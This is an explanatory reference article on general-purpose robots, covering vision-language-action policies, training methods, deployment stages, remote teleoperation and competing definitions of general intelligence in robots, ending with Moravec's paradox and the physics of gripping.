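# When general-purpose robots will be deployed, and what would make a robot generally intelligent

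## What is a general-purpose robot?

A general-purpose robot is a machine meant to do many different physical jobs in many places, without anyone rebuilding or reprogramming it for each one. The term describes an aim, and companies apply it loosely to machines that are still some way from it. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for the research institute Epoch AI, describes a machine that is not general-purpose, a factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An engineer programmed the motion in advance and the production line delivers each frame to the same spot, so the arm needs no information about what a car is. Most industrial robots work this way, and they do their jobs very well.

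A robot that has to tidy an unfamiliar room has none of those supports. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), an announcement from a US start-up that develops control software for robots, describes difficulties at more than one level. The robot must pick up a spoon by the handle and a plate by the edge, even when the dishes are new to it and lie in a dirty pile. It must also put clothes in the laundry hamper and not on the bed, which requires knowledge of how people live rather than skill at gripping.

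There is no sharp line between factory automation and general-purpose robots. Ordinary factory automation already measures its results and corrects for them, so feedback alone does not make a robot general. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a spectrum. Near one end is an industrial arm that grips a part again after it shifts, and at the other is a machine that must work out from an instruction or a demonstration what someone wants.

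### Why a human shape does not settle the matter

General-purpose robots are "usually, but not always, humanoid in form", according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. One exception is the SeeLight S1, a pair of arms on a wheeled base made by the Chinese firm GigaAI. Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers* reports that GigaAI calls it the first general-purpose robot for the home. Rivière and Denain conclude that the humanoid form is rarely the best one for industrial work.

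Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* relays a sensible argument for giving robots a human shape: people designed doors, stairs, tools and kitchens around human bodies. But this argument only covers access. Legs will get a robot up the stairs, but its ability to sort laundry there still depends on its hands and software.

A human shape doesn't show that a robot is general either. Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, acknowledges in its January 2026 announcement *Introducing Helix 02* that most humanoids that jump, dance or do yoga are replaying pre-planned motions with little feedback. If an object shifts, the behaviour fails. Such a humanoid is more like the welding arm than like the robot tidying a room.

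Roboticists use the word "embodiment" for the particular body that a control program runs on, including its joints, hands and sensors. One program can work on several embodiments. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes software that folded T-shirts on a pair of heavy industrial arms, although the company had collected its examples of T-shirt folding on a much smaller robot.

### From an instruction to a movement

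Suppose someone tells a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen to put the cups in the sink. The robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. Policies are now usually neural networks. A policy that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into movements is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write such a policy as *π*(*A*ₜ | *o*ₜ), the probability of each possible stretch of movement *A*ₜ given the robot's observations *o*ₜ at time *t*. The observations are the current camera images, the instruction, and readings of the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. *A*ₜ is a "chunk" of *H* consecutive actions, so each run of the network produces a short piece of motion rather than a single action.

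In π0.5, *H* is 50 and a chunk lasts one second. The network first outputs the next step as text, such as "pick up the cup". It then computes 50 successive sets of joint commands to carry out that step, and the motors follow them. The cycle then repeats with new camera images. If the cup has slipped onto its side, the network computes the next chunk from images that show it there, so programmers don't need to write a rule for slipping cups. Physical Intelligence tested this by having people interfere while the robot worked, and reports that the policy coped with the disturbance.

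Large policies compute only a few times a second, but a robot arm needs tens of commands a second to move smoothly, so the policy outputs a chunk of several actions at a time. The robot pauses after every chunk if it stops to compute the next one. If it computes while moving, it may jerk because the new chunk can begin with a different motion from the one under way. One remedy, real-time chunking, keeps fixed the actions that will run before the new chunk is ready and has the network generate the rest to follow smoothly from them.

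A humanoid also has to stay upright while it reaches for the cup, so Figure uses three layered control loops. A slow network interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and a third corrects balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

Kadam and Parsa point out that most VLAs act only on what they currently observe. Once somebody shuts the cupboard door, nothing in the policy's input indicates that there are cups behind it. Researchers have built memory systems for robots, but long histories take a lot of compute to process, and a policy trained on them can learn to rely on cues that are irrelevant to the right action.

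### How a policy is trained

A VLA is first trained as a vision-language model, on pictures and text from the web, and then trained further to output movements. Google's RT-2 (2023), for which its developers introduced the term VLA, represented robot actions as text, so that the network could produce them the way it produces words. Researchers hope that what the model learned from the web will help it control a robot. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has practised picking up red pencils, which should not need new examples and retraining to pick up blue ones.

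The robot learns its movements mostly by imitation. A person controls the robot, often from a distance (teleoperation), while a computer records the images, the instruction and every joint command. Training then adjusts the network until its output matches what the person did. Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of such recordings for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. Errors can compound in imitation learning, because a small error puts the robot in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, where its next error is likely to be larger. Predicting movements in whole chunks reduces this compounding. The data are also scarce, because each hour of recording takes an hour of somebody's work with a physical robot.

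Reinforcement learning adds trial and error. In Recap, a method that Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025, the robot attempts the task itself and a person steps in when things go wrong. A second network estimates how well an attempt should be going, and each action is labeled by how much better or worse than expected it turned out. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels, so it can learn from bad attempts too. Kadam and Parsa report results for laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly. On the hardest of these tasks, the method more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved the failures.

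Trial and error with real objects breaks things. A simulated attempt can restart from a saved state, but *Physical AI* observes that a spilled chemical or a damaged component may be impossible to restore. Figure therefore trained its balance network entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments. No simulator gets friction, weight and lighting exactly right, so a policy that walks perfectly across a simulated floor may stumble on a real one. This loss of performance is called the simulation-to-reality gap. Developers usually address it by varying the simulated conditions at random during training, in the hope that real conditions will fall within the range. Figure says its balance network moved straight to physical robots this way.

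Video of people is the cheapest source of training data but the most indirect, because a video of someone washing dishes contains no joint commands. Some researchers train a network to find a compact code for what changes from one frame to the next, then add a small decoder that translates the code into commands for a particular robot. NVIDIA used 20,000 hours of first-person video in training its GR00T N1.7 model. Figure collects its own video through a phone app, and its *Introducing Index* reports more than 44,000 contributors a week. Figure's *Project Go-Big* claims that the company's robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces from such video alone.

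Developers mix these sources. To test what each contributes, Physical Intelligence trained versions of π0.5 with parts of the data left out, then asked the robot to put named objects, of kinds absent from its robot data, into a drawer. The version trained on all the data did 94% of the individual steps correctly. Leaving out only the web data lowered the score to 74%, and leaving out only the recordings from stationary robots in many other homes lowered it to 31%. In ordinary cleaning tasks, the web data made almost no difference (83% with it, 82% without), while the recordings from other homes still made a large one. So the web data seems to help a robot mainly with recognizing unfamiliar things. The company ran these tests on its own product.

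### Fine-tuning and zero-shot

Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing policy on examples of one task or one robot, is still the normal way to get good results. Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes a network that had handled logistics work and learned to fold laundry when the company changed only the dataset. This is a real advance over reprogramming, but someone still has to collect a dataset for every new job, so it is far from a machine that can do whatever a household needs.

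In a zero-shot test, the opposite of fine-tuning, the robot faces something it had no specific training for. What is new varies from test to test. When Figure tested its Helix 2.5 policy in 30 homes in September 2026, the homes and the objects in them were new to the robots, but the robots had received task-specific training elsewhere, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. In the T-shirt example, the job was familiar, but the body was new, at least for that job. Physical Intelligence also tried a new job, asking a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer when its training data had no demonstrations of the task. The robot did part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish. Even this job was not entirely new, since after a long search the company found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer.

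A policy that works in new homes may still fail at new tasks, and readers can't tell from the term "zero-shot" in a headline whether the test involved new homes or new tasks.

### From demonstration to scale

News about robots tends to run together four stages that are very different as evidence.

A filmed demonstration shows that a robot did a task at least once, but not that it can do it hundreds of times a day for years, which the Hindustan Times article describes as much harder. In January 2026 Figure released a four-minute film of a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher with plastic dishes, performing 61 actions in a row without human help. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, there was no error rate, no count of the attempts behind the film, and no indication of how the robot would perform in a different kitchen.

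A pilot is a limited trial at a customer's site. BMW ran one for ten months in 2025 at its plant in South Carolina, where Figure 02 robots fetched sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. They moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers and improved the plant's wireless coverage for the pilot. This is far better evidence than a film, but the robots, though human-shaped, did only one job in a place prepared for them.

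A robot is deployed when it regularly does work that someone depends on. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads heavy boxes from containers, is deployed in warehouses of the clothing company Gap. Selling or shipping a robot does not count as deployment, because the robot may then sit in a laboratory or a cupboard.

A robot is deployed at scale when many sites use it and buying it is routine. Amazon has more than a million robotic units in its facilities, most of them with limited autonomy according to Rivière and Denain. So a robot can reach this last stage without being general, and at present narrow robots have gone furthest. The most versatile robots mostly remain in demonstrations and pilots.

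### Autonomy with and without remote help

A robot working in a real home or warehouse may also be partly controlled by a person elsewhere. NEO, a home humanoid sold by the company 1X, does basic chores alone by default. For a job it cannot yet do, the owner books a session with a 1X employee, who sees through the robot's cameras and steers it with a virtual-reality headset. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report of November 2026, adds that every session also provides training data, which is meant to make such help unnecessary. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, from February 2026, suggested that NEO probably couldn't handle tasks longer than 30 seconds on its own.

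In other systems, a person steps in only when something goes wrong. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes an account from Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses. Ultra reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, with a remote team handling the rest. If that figure is a share of working time (the account does not define it), the team would have been in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. This could be a good business, but it still needs a staffed control room, and one operator can look after many such robots only if they do not all get stuck at once.

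A person can also help a robot without controlling it. Physical Intelligence's robot did much better with an air fryer once a person talked it through the task step by step, but a robot that needs someone to supply the plan is not fully autonomous. Viewers cannot always tell when a robot is getting help. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus humanoids poured drinks and chatted with guests while people remotely controlled some of their actions, which Elon Musk did not mention on stage.

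## What would count as practical general intelligence in a robot?

Researchers disagree about what intelligence means, and whether a performance like that of the Optimus humanoids at Tesla's event shows intelligence in the robot depends on the definition. Most of their definitions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Practical general intelligence in a robot is narrower and doesn't require skills such as passing law exams. It is the ability to complete a wide range of useful physical tasks, without advance notice, in unfamiliar places, and at a stated reliability, speed and level of human help.

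### Single tests

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the best-known test, the coffee test. In Manifold's forecasting question about it, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, identify the tools and ingredients it needs and make a cup of coffee. Assembly Magazine reported that Wozniak challenged entrepreneurs to build a robot that could walk into his own house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup. That version is easier, because a developer could map Wozniak's house and rehearse on his coffee machine for months, which would be impossible in a house chosen on the day.

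The coffee test is better than it sounds because kitchens differ. The coffee may be in any cupboard, and a robot trained on capsule machines might find only a cafetière. But the test covers only one drink, and its four steps don't specify how many houses the robot must visit, how many attempts it gets or how long it may take. A robot could therefore pass after taking three hours and breaking two cups.

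Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed a harder version, cooking competently in any kitchen, as one of five tasks for AGI. The other four, which include understanding a novel and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, don't require a body. In *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) point out that failing some of the tasks on such a list may show that a system is not generally intelligent, but it is unclear whether passing them all would show that it is.

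Videos of robots folding laundry impress people because roboticists could not get robots to do this a few years ago, and viewers may wrongly conclude that such a robot could do anything. An article in IEEE Spectrum argues that basic folding happens to suit present techniques, and that a general-purpose robot will need new ones. It proposes a set of "Humanoid Olympic" events instead, all beyond the state of the art.

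Jim Fan, a director of AI at the chip company NVIDIA, proposes a physical version of the Turing test that is not tied to any one task. In Alan Turing's original, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In Fan's 2026 version, quoted in Humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes*, a robot passes if "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task." Glasp's *The Physical Turing Test* (2025) summarizes a talk for the investment firm Sequoia Capital in which Fan presented an earlier version.

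Fan's test is flawed because the judge sees only the result. If a person steers the robot from another room, the result looks human and the robot passes. If a robot ironed shirts more evenly than any person could, it would fail, because the judge could tell that a person hadn't done it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models with Daily Composite Tasks in Home Environments*, object that Turing's test relies heavily on what the judges know, and the same objection applies to Fan's. A tired parent may miss grease behind the kitchen tap that a professional cleaner would find.

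The forecasting site Metaculus uses a much more detailed test. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) collects forecasts of when such a system will arrive, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria. One unified software system must be able to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges do their best to expose it;
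- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions that a person could read;
- score at least 75% in every subject of a large question-and-answer test, and at least 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem.

"Unified" means that the system can, for example, report its progress aloud while it builds the car. The rule excludes a bundle of separate programs, each specialized for one of the four tasks.

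Assembling the model car is the only physical requirement, so it is the only test of "general robotic capabilities". It would take impressive dexterity. But the robot gets the plan from the instructions, can work at one table, and can be fitted with whatever hands suit the job, since the criteria allow "appropriate actuators". One success is also enough, and that would show almost nothing about reliability, because a robot with a 5% success rate has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. The question can even resolve without a demonstration, through a confident and credible statement by the developers or a majority vote of a three-person committee. A forecast date for this question is therefore very different from a forecast of when a robot could run a household.

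### Level scales

Roboticists have borrowed the idea of grading machines by level from self-driving cars. *Toward Embodied AGI* (Wang and Sun, 2025) sets out five levels of progress toward its goal, a machine that interacts in a human-like way and performs diverse, open-ended tasks in the real world as proficiently as a person.

| Level | What the robot can do | What its body must add |
|---|---|---|
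| L1 | One well-defined task, such as grasping objects, with some tolerance for new conditions | Robustness |
| L2 | Sequences of known skills, such as grasping and then cutting, which it works out from an instruction | Responsiveness |
| L3 | Many kinds of task, with quick reactions to change, but not reliably when a task is entirely new | A full set of senses |
| L4 | A broad range of tasks it has never met before | Accuracy |
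| L5 | A wide spectrum of people's daily needs, with self-awareness and an understanding of social relationships | Safety |

Wang and Sun placed the robots of 2025 between L1 and L2. They judged that Physical Intelligence's π0.5 fell short of L3 because it generalized mainly to new homes and much less to new kinds of task. They made this assessment before π0.7 and Figure's Helix 02 came out.

The scale combines abilities that a robot could have separately. A robot that could do every chore in an unfamiliar house but had no self-awareness would never reach L5. The scale also oddly leaves safety until last. Wang and Sun want the body of an L5 robot to have a mechanism that blocks dangerous intentions, but an L3 robot in a kitchen would already be handling knives and boiling water near people. And the levels have no numerical thresholds, so an L1 robot that works "reliably" might succeed 90%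 of the time or 99.99%.

*A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale, from IR-L0 to IR-L4, which grades robots on their autonomy, the difficulty of their tasks, the environments they can handle and their social understanding. IR-L0 machines, such as welding robots, follow a fixed program or a remote operator. IR-L1 robots, such as cleaning machines, react to simple sensors by rule. An IR-L2 robot can switch between jobs on a spoken command, for example from delivering water to guiding a visitor, but a person still supervises it. An IR-L3 robot makes its own decisions in changing surroundings and responds to people's moods. The paper's example is a care robot that notices distress in an elderly patient's voice and face, then comforts the patient or raises an alarm. An IR-L4 robot is completely independent in any environment and has empathy and ethical judgement.

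Long and colleagues also list likely hardware and algorithms for each level. They suggest finite-state machines, which are sets of rules for switching between behaviours, at IR-L2, and neural networks trained by trial and error at IR-L3. This confuses a robot's method with its ability. A robot controlled by a modern neural network may still drop every second plate. Morris and colleagues advise defining general intelligence by what a system can do rather than how it does it, which seems right for robots too.

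The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, has also published AI capability indicators in nine domains, including manipulation, robotic intelligence and social interaction. It calls them a beta version because it thinks a firmer consensus will take more work with AI researchers and psychologists. Separate domains have a clear advantage over a single scale, because a robot with excellent hands and no social sense can get a high grade for manipulation and a low one for social interaction, and nobody has to decide which sets its overall level. ISO 13482, an international standard that Long and colleagues cite, covers the safety of service robots, so a robot could comply with it and still do only one job.

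### Performance across environments, and learning

Tests and scales both depend on somebody's choice of jobs. Two more abstract definitions try to avoid that choice.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments, as Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, summarizes it. Their formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ*.

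As before, *π* is the policy. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the policy's expected total reward in environment *μ*. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula adds up the policy's expected rewards over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, giving simpler environments more weight. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

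This definition is elegant but would be a poor way to choose a robot. Nobody can compute *K* exactly. A real, cluttered kitchen takes an enormously long program to describe, so total failure there would barely lower the score. *K* also depends on which computer the program is written for, and Bennett notes that a suitable choice can make any software agent score as optimal. The definition is still useful in practice for the idea that success should count across many environments.

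François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles for testing AI systems, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. Suppose two robots each fold nine out of ten shirts correctly, one after 5,000 demonstrations and the other after five. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent.

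This difference matters for a general-purpose robot because its owner will eventually want a job done that the developer never thought of. But a robot that learns a job from few examples may still do it badly, for instance by leaving the washing in a wet heap. The definition is also difficult to apply to a VLA, because somebody would have to decide how much of its training on web data counts as practice at folding shirts.

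Bennett objects to both definitions because they treat intelligence as a property of software. He writes *f*₁ for the software, *f*₂ for the hardware it runs on and *f*₃ for the environment, which includes the person who decides whether the job was done. Success is *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), so a change to the hardware or the environment can change the outcome while the software stays the same. For example, if a company fits new rubber pads to a robot's fingers, the robot's success rate with wine glasses might rise from 60% to 90% without the policy becoming any more intelligent. If Bennett is right, the best policy on one robot may not be the best on another, and a score for generality describes a whole robot in a particular kind of environment.

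His own proposal is that system A is more adaptable than system B if A completes every task that B completes and some others. This avoids weights and programs but leaves many pairs of robots unranked. If one robot can cook but not iron and another can iron but not cook, neither is more adaptable.

*Physical AI* sets an even stricter standard. Its "physical AGI" must act effectively across tasks, environments and embodiments, and must acquire new abilities when its existing knowledge falls short, without anyone redesigning it for each task. Requiring several embodiments makes sense for a company that sells one policy for many kinds of robot, but a household with one robot doesn't need that ability.

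### Whether general intelligence needs a body

Bennett's point is about how to measure intelligence. Whether a system without a body could be generally intelligent is a separate dispute.

Morris and colleagues don't make physical ability a condition of AGI, though they accept that it makes a system more general and that a body may turn out to be necessary for learning some mental tasks. They classify systems by generality (narrow or general) and by performance relative to adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "exceptional" one the 99th. These performance levels would suit robots, since one can time a robot and 100 hotel cleaners making the same bed. But the general category covers only non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also leaves out motor skills and touch,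 to measure mental ability rather than the quality of motors and sensors.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticizes Morris and colleagues for excluding physical tasks. These seem no harder to specify than mental tasks, so convenience doesn't explain the exclusion. Putting the mental above the physical is a value judgement. The criticism has some force, because under this exclusion a machine could count as generally intelligent without being able to do most of what a plumber or a nurse does all day.

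Google DeepMind has since moved slightly towards the critics' position. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Movement now counts, but only as part of one faculty, "generation", which also covers speech, text and computer control. The paper proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It would measure speed separately, because a self-driving car, for example, has to recognize a hazard in time as well as correctly. It also warns that tests of mental faculties are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do.

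Other researchers think general intelligence requires a body. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), their report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, but add that a body may not be sufficient. They argue that the only agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of animals such as octopuses and chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of humans. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a body's limits, its energy use and the constant link between sensing and moving are part of intelligence itself. It still considers VLAs such as π0 a real advance, because they learn from recordings of robots moving and not from text alone.

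The argument from examples is fairly weak, because every agreed example of an intelligent agent also eats and breathes, and few people think a machine must do so. Ma and Narayanan (2026) take a middle position in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They argue that intelligence requires grounding, which is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for, such as the word "cup" and actual cups. They say a body provides grounding but is not the only way to get it.

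Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a body. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated system as embodied if it senses and acts on its surroundings, so a program with no physical parts could meet their condition. This puts them closer to Ma and Narayanan than their slogans suggest. *What General Intelligence Requires* is further from Ma and Narayanan's position because it ties cognition to a physical, biological substrate.

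Zhang and colleagues argue that any test of AGI needs an embodied environment. They gave 17 AI models control of a virtual person in a simulated home and set them chores and games modelled on what children learn by the age of six. The simulator supplied the name and position of each object and offered ready-made actions, such as walking to a cup and picking it up, so the models needed no manual skill. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 24.53 out of 100, scoring 68 for choosing gifts and 5 for jigsaw puzzles. These models date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. Their fluency with language did not make them competent at tasks in a simulated home, even with the physical movements handled for them, though this doesn't show that intelligence needs a body.

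The philosophical question of whether intelligence requires a body matters less for robots than it seems to, because they already have bodies. An announcement of AGI under a definition that excludes physical tasks would be very weak evidence that a robot can clean a bathroom.

### A working definition in six quantities

A robot has practical general intelligence in a specified kind of place to the degree that it completes useful physical tasks there that nobody prepared it for. This definition is the reference's own synthesis, not an established standard. Six quantities measure how far a robot meets it.

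Breadth of tasks is the share of a long list of jobs that the robot can do to the required standard. For a home robot, the list might contain 200 chores. Someone other than the developer should write the list and draw the chores at random, since a developer will naturally pick the ones its robot is good at.

Novelty of setting describes whether the building, the objects, the task, or all three were new to the robot in the test. A robot that works well in a house where its developer collected training data has shown very little general ability.

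Reliability is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the whole task. It is measured separately for each job, because an average over all jobs can hide one that always fails.

Speed is the time the robot takes compared with an ordinary adult who does the same job in the same place.

Human help is the minutes of a person's attention that the robot uses per hour of work. It includes remote control, spoken coaching, putting things back after a failure and teaching the robot a new job. Counting teaching time captures the useful part of Chollet's definition, because a robot that learns from five demonstrations takes far less of its owner's time than one that needs 5,000.

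Harm is the number of injuries, breakages and dangerous near misses per hour of work. It needs to be counted separately so that successes cannot offset it. Otherwise, a robot that completes 99 chores and scalds a child during the hundredth would score 99%.

If any one of the six requirements were left out, a robot that nobody would call generally capable could pass the test. Without the speed requirement, a robot could spend all day on one dishwasher, and without the novelty requirement, it could rehearse every task in the test house beforehand.

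The six quantities don't combine into a single score, so someone has to set a threshold for each to decide whether a robot qualifies. For illustration, a home robot might have to do 80% of the 200 chores in 20 homes that neither it nor its developer has seen, with a chore counted only if at least 95% of attempts succeed. It might be allowed twice the time an adult takes and two minutes of help per hour, and it would have to injure nobody. The right thresholds depend on the job. A robot that lifts patients needs to be more reliable than one that folds towels, because a patient who is lifted badly may die.

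A serious drawback of this definition is how long it takes to test. Trying each of 200 chores once in each of 20 homes means 4,000 attempts. At ten minutes each, that is about 670 hours of robot time, plus the time of the people who watch and keep count. Filming one robot making coffee takes much less work, which helps explain why there are so many videos of that kind.

### Three robots under every definition

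The first of three hypothetical robots is a factory arm that drives one kind of screw and fails once in 10,000 attempts. The second is a home robot that attempts any chore without human help and completes half. The third completes 98% of household chores, but a person with a headset controls it all the time.

| Definition | Factory arm | Home robot | Teleoperated robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee test | Fails | Passes about half the time | Fails if the robot must act alone |
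| Fan's physical Turing test | Passes on its one task | Passes on the chores it finishes well | Nearly always passes |
| Metaculus's model car | Fails | May pass after enough attempts | Fails, because it is not autonomous |
| Wang and Sun | L1 at most | L3 at most | No level of its own |
| Long and colleagues | IR-L0 | Between IR-L2 and IR-L3 | IR-L0 |
| Morris and colleagues | Narrow | Its chores don't count towards AGI | Level 0, "non-AI" |
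| Legg and Hutter | Low | Higher | High only if the operator is part of the system |
| Chollet | Low, since it learns nothing new | Unknown without its training history | The learning is the operator's |
| Bennett | No ranking against the home robot unless that robot can also drive the screw | No ranking against the arm unless it can also drive the screw | Above the home robot if it can do all the same chores and the operator counts |
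| *Physical AI* | Fails | Many tasks and places, but one body | Fails without its operator |
| Six quantities | Fails on breadth | Fails on reliability | Fails on human help |

The definitions disagree most about the teleoperated robot. It passes Fan's test because the judge looks only at the finished chore. Long and colleagues put it on the same level as the factory arm, because in both machines every movement comes from outside, from a programmer or an operator. Morris and colleagues put systems in which people do the thinking at Level 0, and their example is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks online. A customer who only wants a clean kitchen may not mind who does the thinking. But the robot only moves the labour somewhere else, and a million such robots working at once would need a million operators.

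How to judge the home robot depends on what "completes half" means. It might do 100 of the 200 chores every time and the other 100 never. Its owner would soon learn which chores it could do, and would have a very useful machine with a breadth of 50%. Or it might fail at every chore half the time, unpredictably. Then no chore would meet the 95% threshold, its breadth would be zero, and the owner would have to check everything it did. The average success rate is the same in both cases. A single test, such as making coffee, can overrate the second robot, because it would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts.

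The factory arm is not general under any of the definitions, though it is the only one of the three reliable enough to run all night in a factory.

Actual products won't fit these three cases as neatly. Suppose the home robot could tell when a chore was going wrong and call the remote operator only for those chores. It would then complete nearly all its chores with perhaps 30 minutes of human help per hour instead of 60, and each improvement in its policy would reduce that number further. The six quantities would show this steady progress, whereas a pass-or-fail rule requiring full autonomy would show none until the robot stopped needing help altogether. Morris and colleagues regard knowing when to ask for help as a key prerequisite for generality. In a home, it may also prevent broken dishes, even if some chores are delayed.

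## Why are everyday physical skills hard for robots to learn?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. For example, a chess robot can now choose a move easily but has more difficulty picking up the piece.

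Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, moving and grabbing things for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has favored those that did it well. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. On this account, people struggle with arithmetic because their ability to do it has had little time to evolve, not because arithmetic is intrinsically difficult. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, expected computers to take over most work with information while people continued to do construction, repair and cleaning.

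Moravec also estimated how much computing power perception takes. The retina performs detections on about a million regions of an image ten times a second. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he estimates that a computer needs a few hundred instructions for each similar detection, so matching the retina would take a few billion instructions a second. He recalls elsewhere that the computers in early AI laboratories ran about one million instructions a second, and that serious analysis of a single image took hours.

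If a lack of computing power made these skills hard, faster computers should have made them easier, as happened with vision. Object recognition improved dramatically around 2012, when researchers began to run neural networks on graphics chips. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, points out that people used to cite vision as an example of the paradox and have quietly stopped. Most of the ideas behind the breakthrough already existed when Moravec published his book. The paradox therefore doesn't predict when a hard skill will become easy, and Narayanan warns against treating it as reassurance about robots.

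More broadly, Narayanan complains that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks, each rated by how hard it is for people and for machines. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one but not the other, such as playing football or searching the web. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, like judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, like predicting share prices. The pattern might disappear if all of these were included.

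He seems right that we can't use the paradox to rank future robot skills, but it is still a good warning against judging a robot by how hard its performance would be for a person.

### The blind gymnast

At Beijing's Spring Festival Gala in February 2026, humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree vaulted over tables, handled weapons and did a backflip off a wall. Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* (2026) notes that the company's robots looked stiff and clumsy at the same festival a year earlier. But *Robots are really advancing because they're learning to think for themselves* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that people in the industry consider acrobatics a misleading sign of progress.

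To explain why, NVIDIA's Jim Fan compares a robot doing a backflip to a blind gymnast. The robot needs to know its joint angles, its tilt and how fast it is turning. Sensors inside its body supply all of this, so it can do the backflip without seeing. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics start-up Skild AI, gave a similar explanation at a conference that Fortune (2025) covered. He said an acrobatic robot touches only the ground, whereas a robot doing a chore must constantly use sight to correct its movements.

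A simulator can model a robot's body and a flat floor well enough to train athletic moves. CMU Robotics Institute's *New Framework From CMU, NVIDIA Enables Stiff Humanoids To Move With Agility* describes a method that trains jumps and kicks in simulation, uses recordings from the real robot to correct the simulator's errors, and transfers the improved motions back to the robot. Another system, ZEST, starts from motion capture, video or animation. According to RTVI's Russian report *В США научили человекоподобных роботов ходить колесом и крутить сальто назад*, ZEST's developers used it to teach robots cartwheels and continuous backflips.

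A blind dishwasher would get nowhere. Every sink holds a different pile, and the pile shifts whenever the robot takes something out of it.

Ball games fall somewhere between the two. AthenaZero, a stationary research robot with two arms, hit 27 of 33 tennis balls thrown at about 48 km/h, according to Digitec's *Throwing, catching, hitting*. A timing error of two milliseconds could cause a miss. But the robot had help from infrared cameras placed around it to track the ball, and few kitchens have such cameras. The same robot has since learned basic juggling patterns in under ten minutes of practice using camera-based perception, so combining sight and movement is clearly possible. Juggling is still simpler than washing up in one respect, because the robot only has to catch and throw each ball, not scrub it or slide it into a rack.

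### Contact, friction and touch

Suppose a robot holds a glass between two fingers. The glass stays put if

2*μN* ≥ *W*,

where *N* is the force with which each finger presses, *W* is the weight of the glass and *μ* is the coefficient of friction, which is lower for slippery surfaces. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If *μ* is 0.5 when the glass is dry, each finger has to press with at least 2.9 newtons. If washing-up water lowers *μ* to 0.3, the minimum rises to 4.9. A robot that presses with 4 newtons will hold the dry glass and drop the wet one, and the two grips may look identical on camera.

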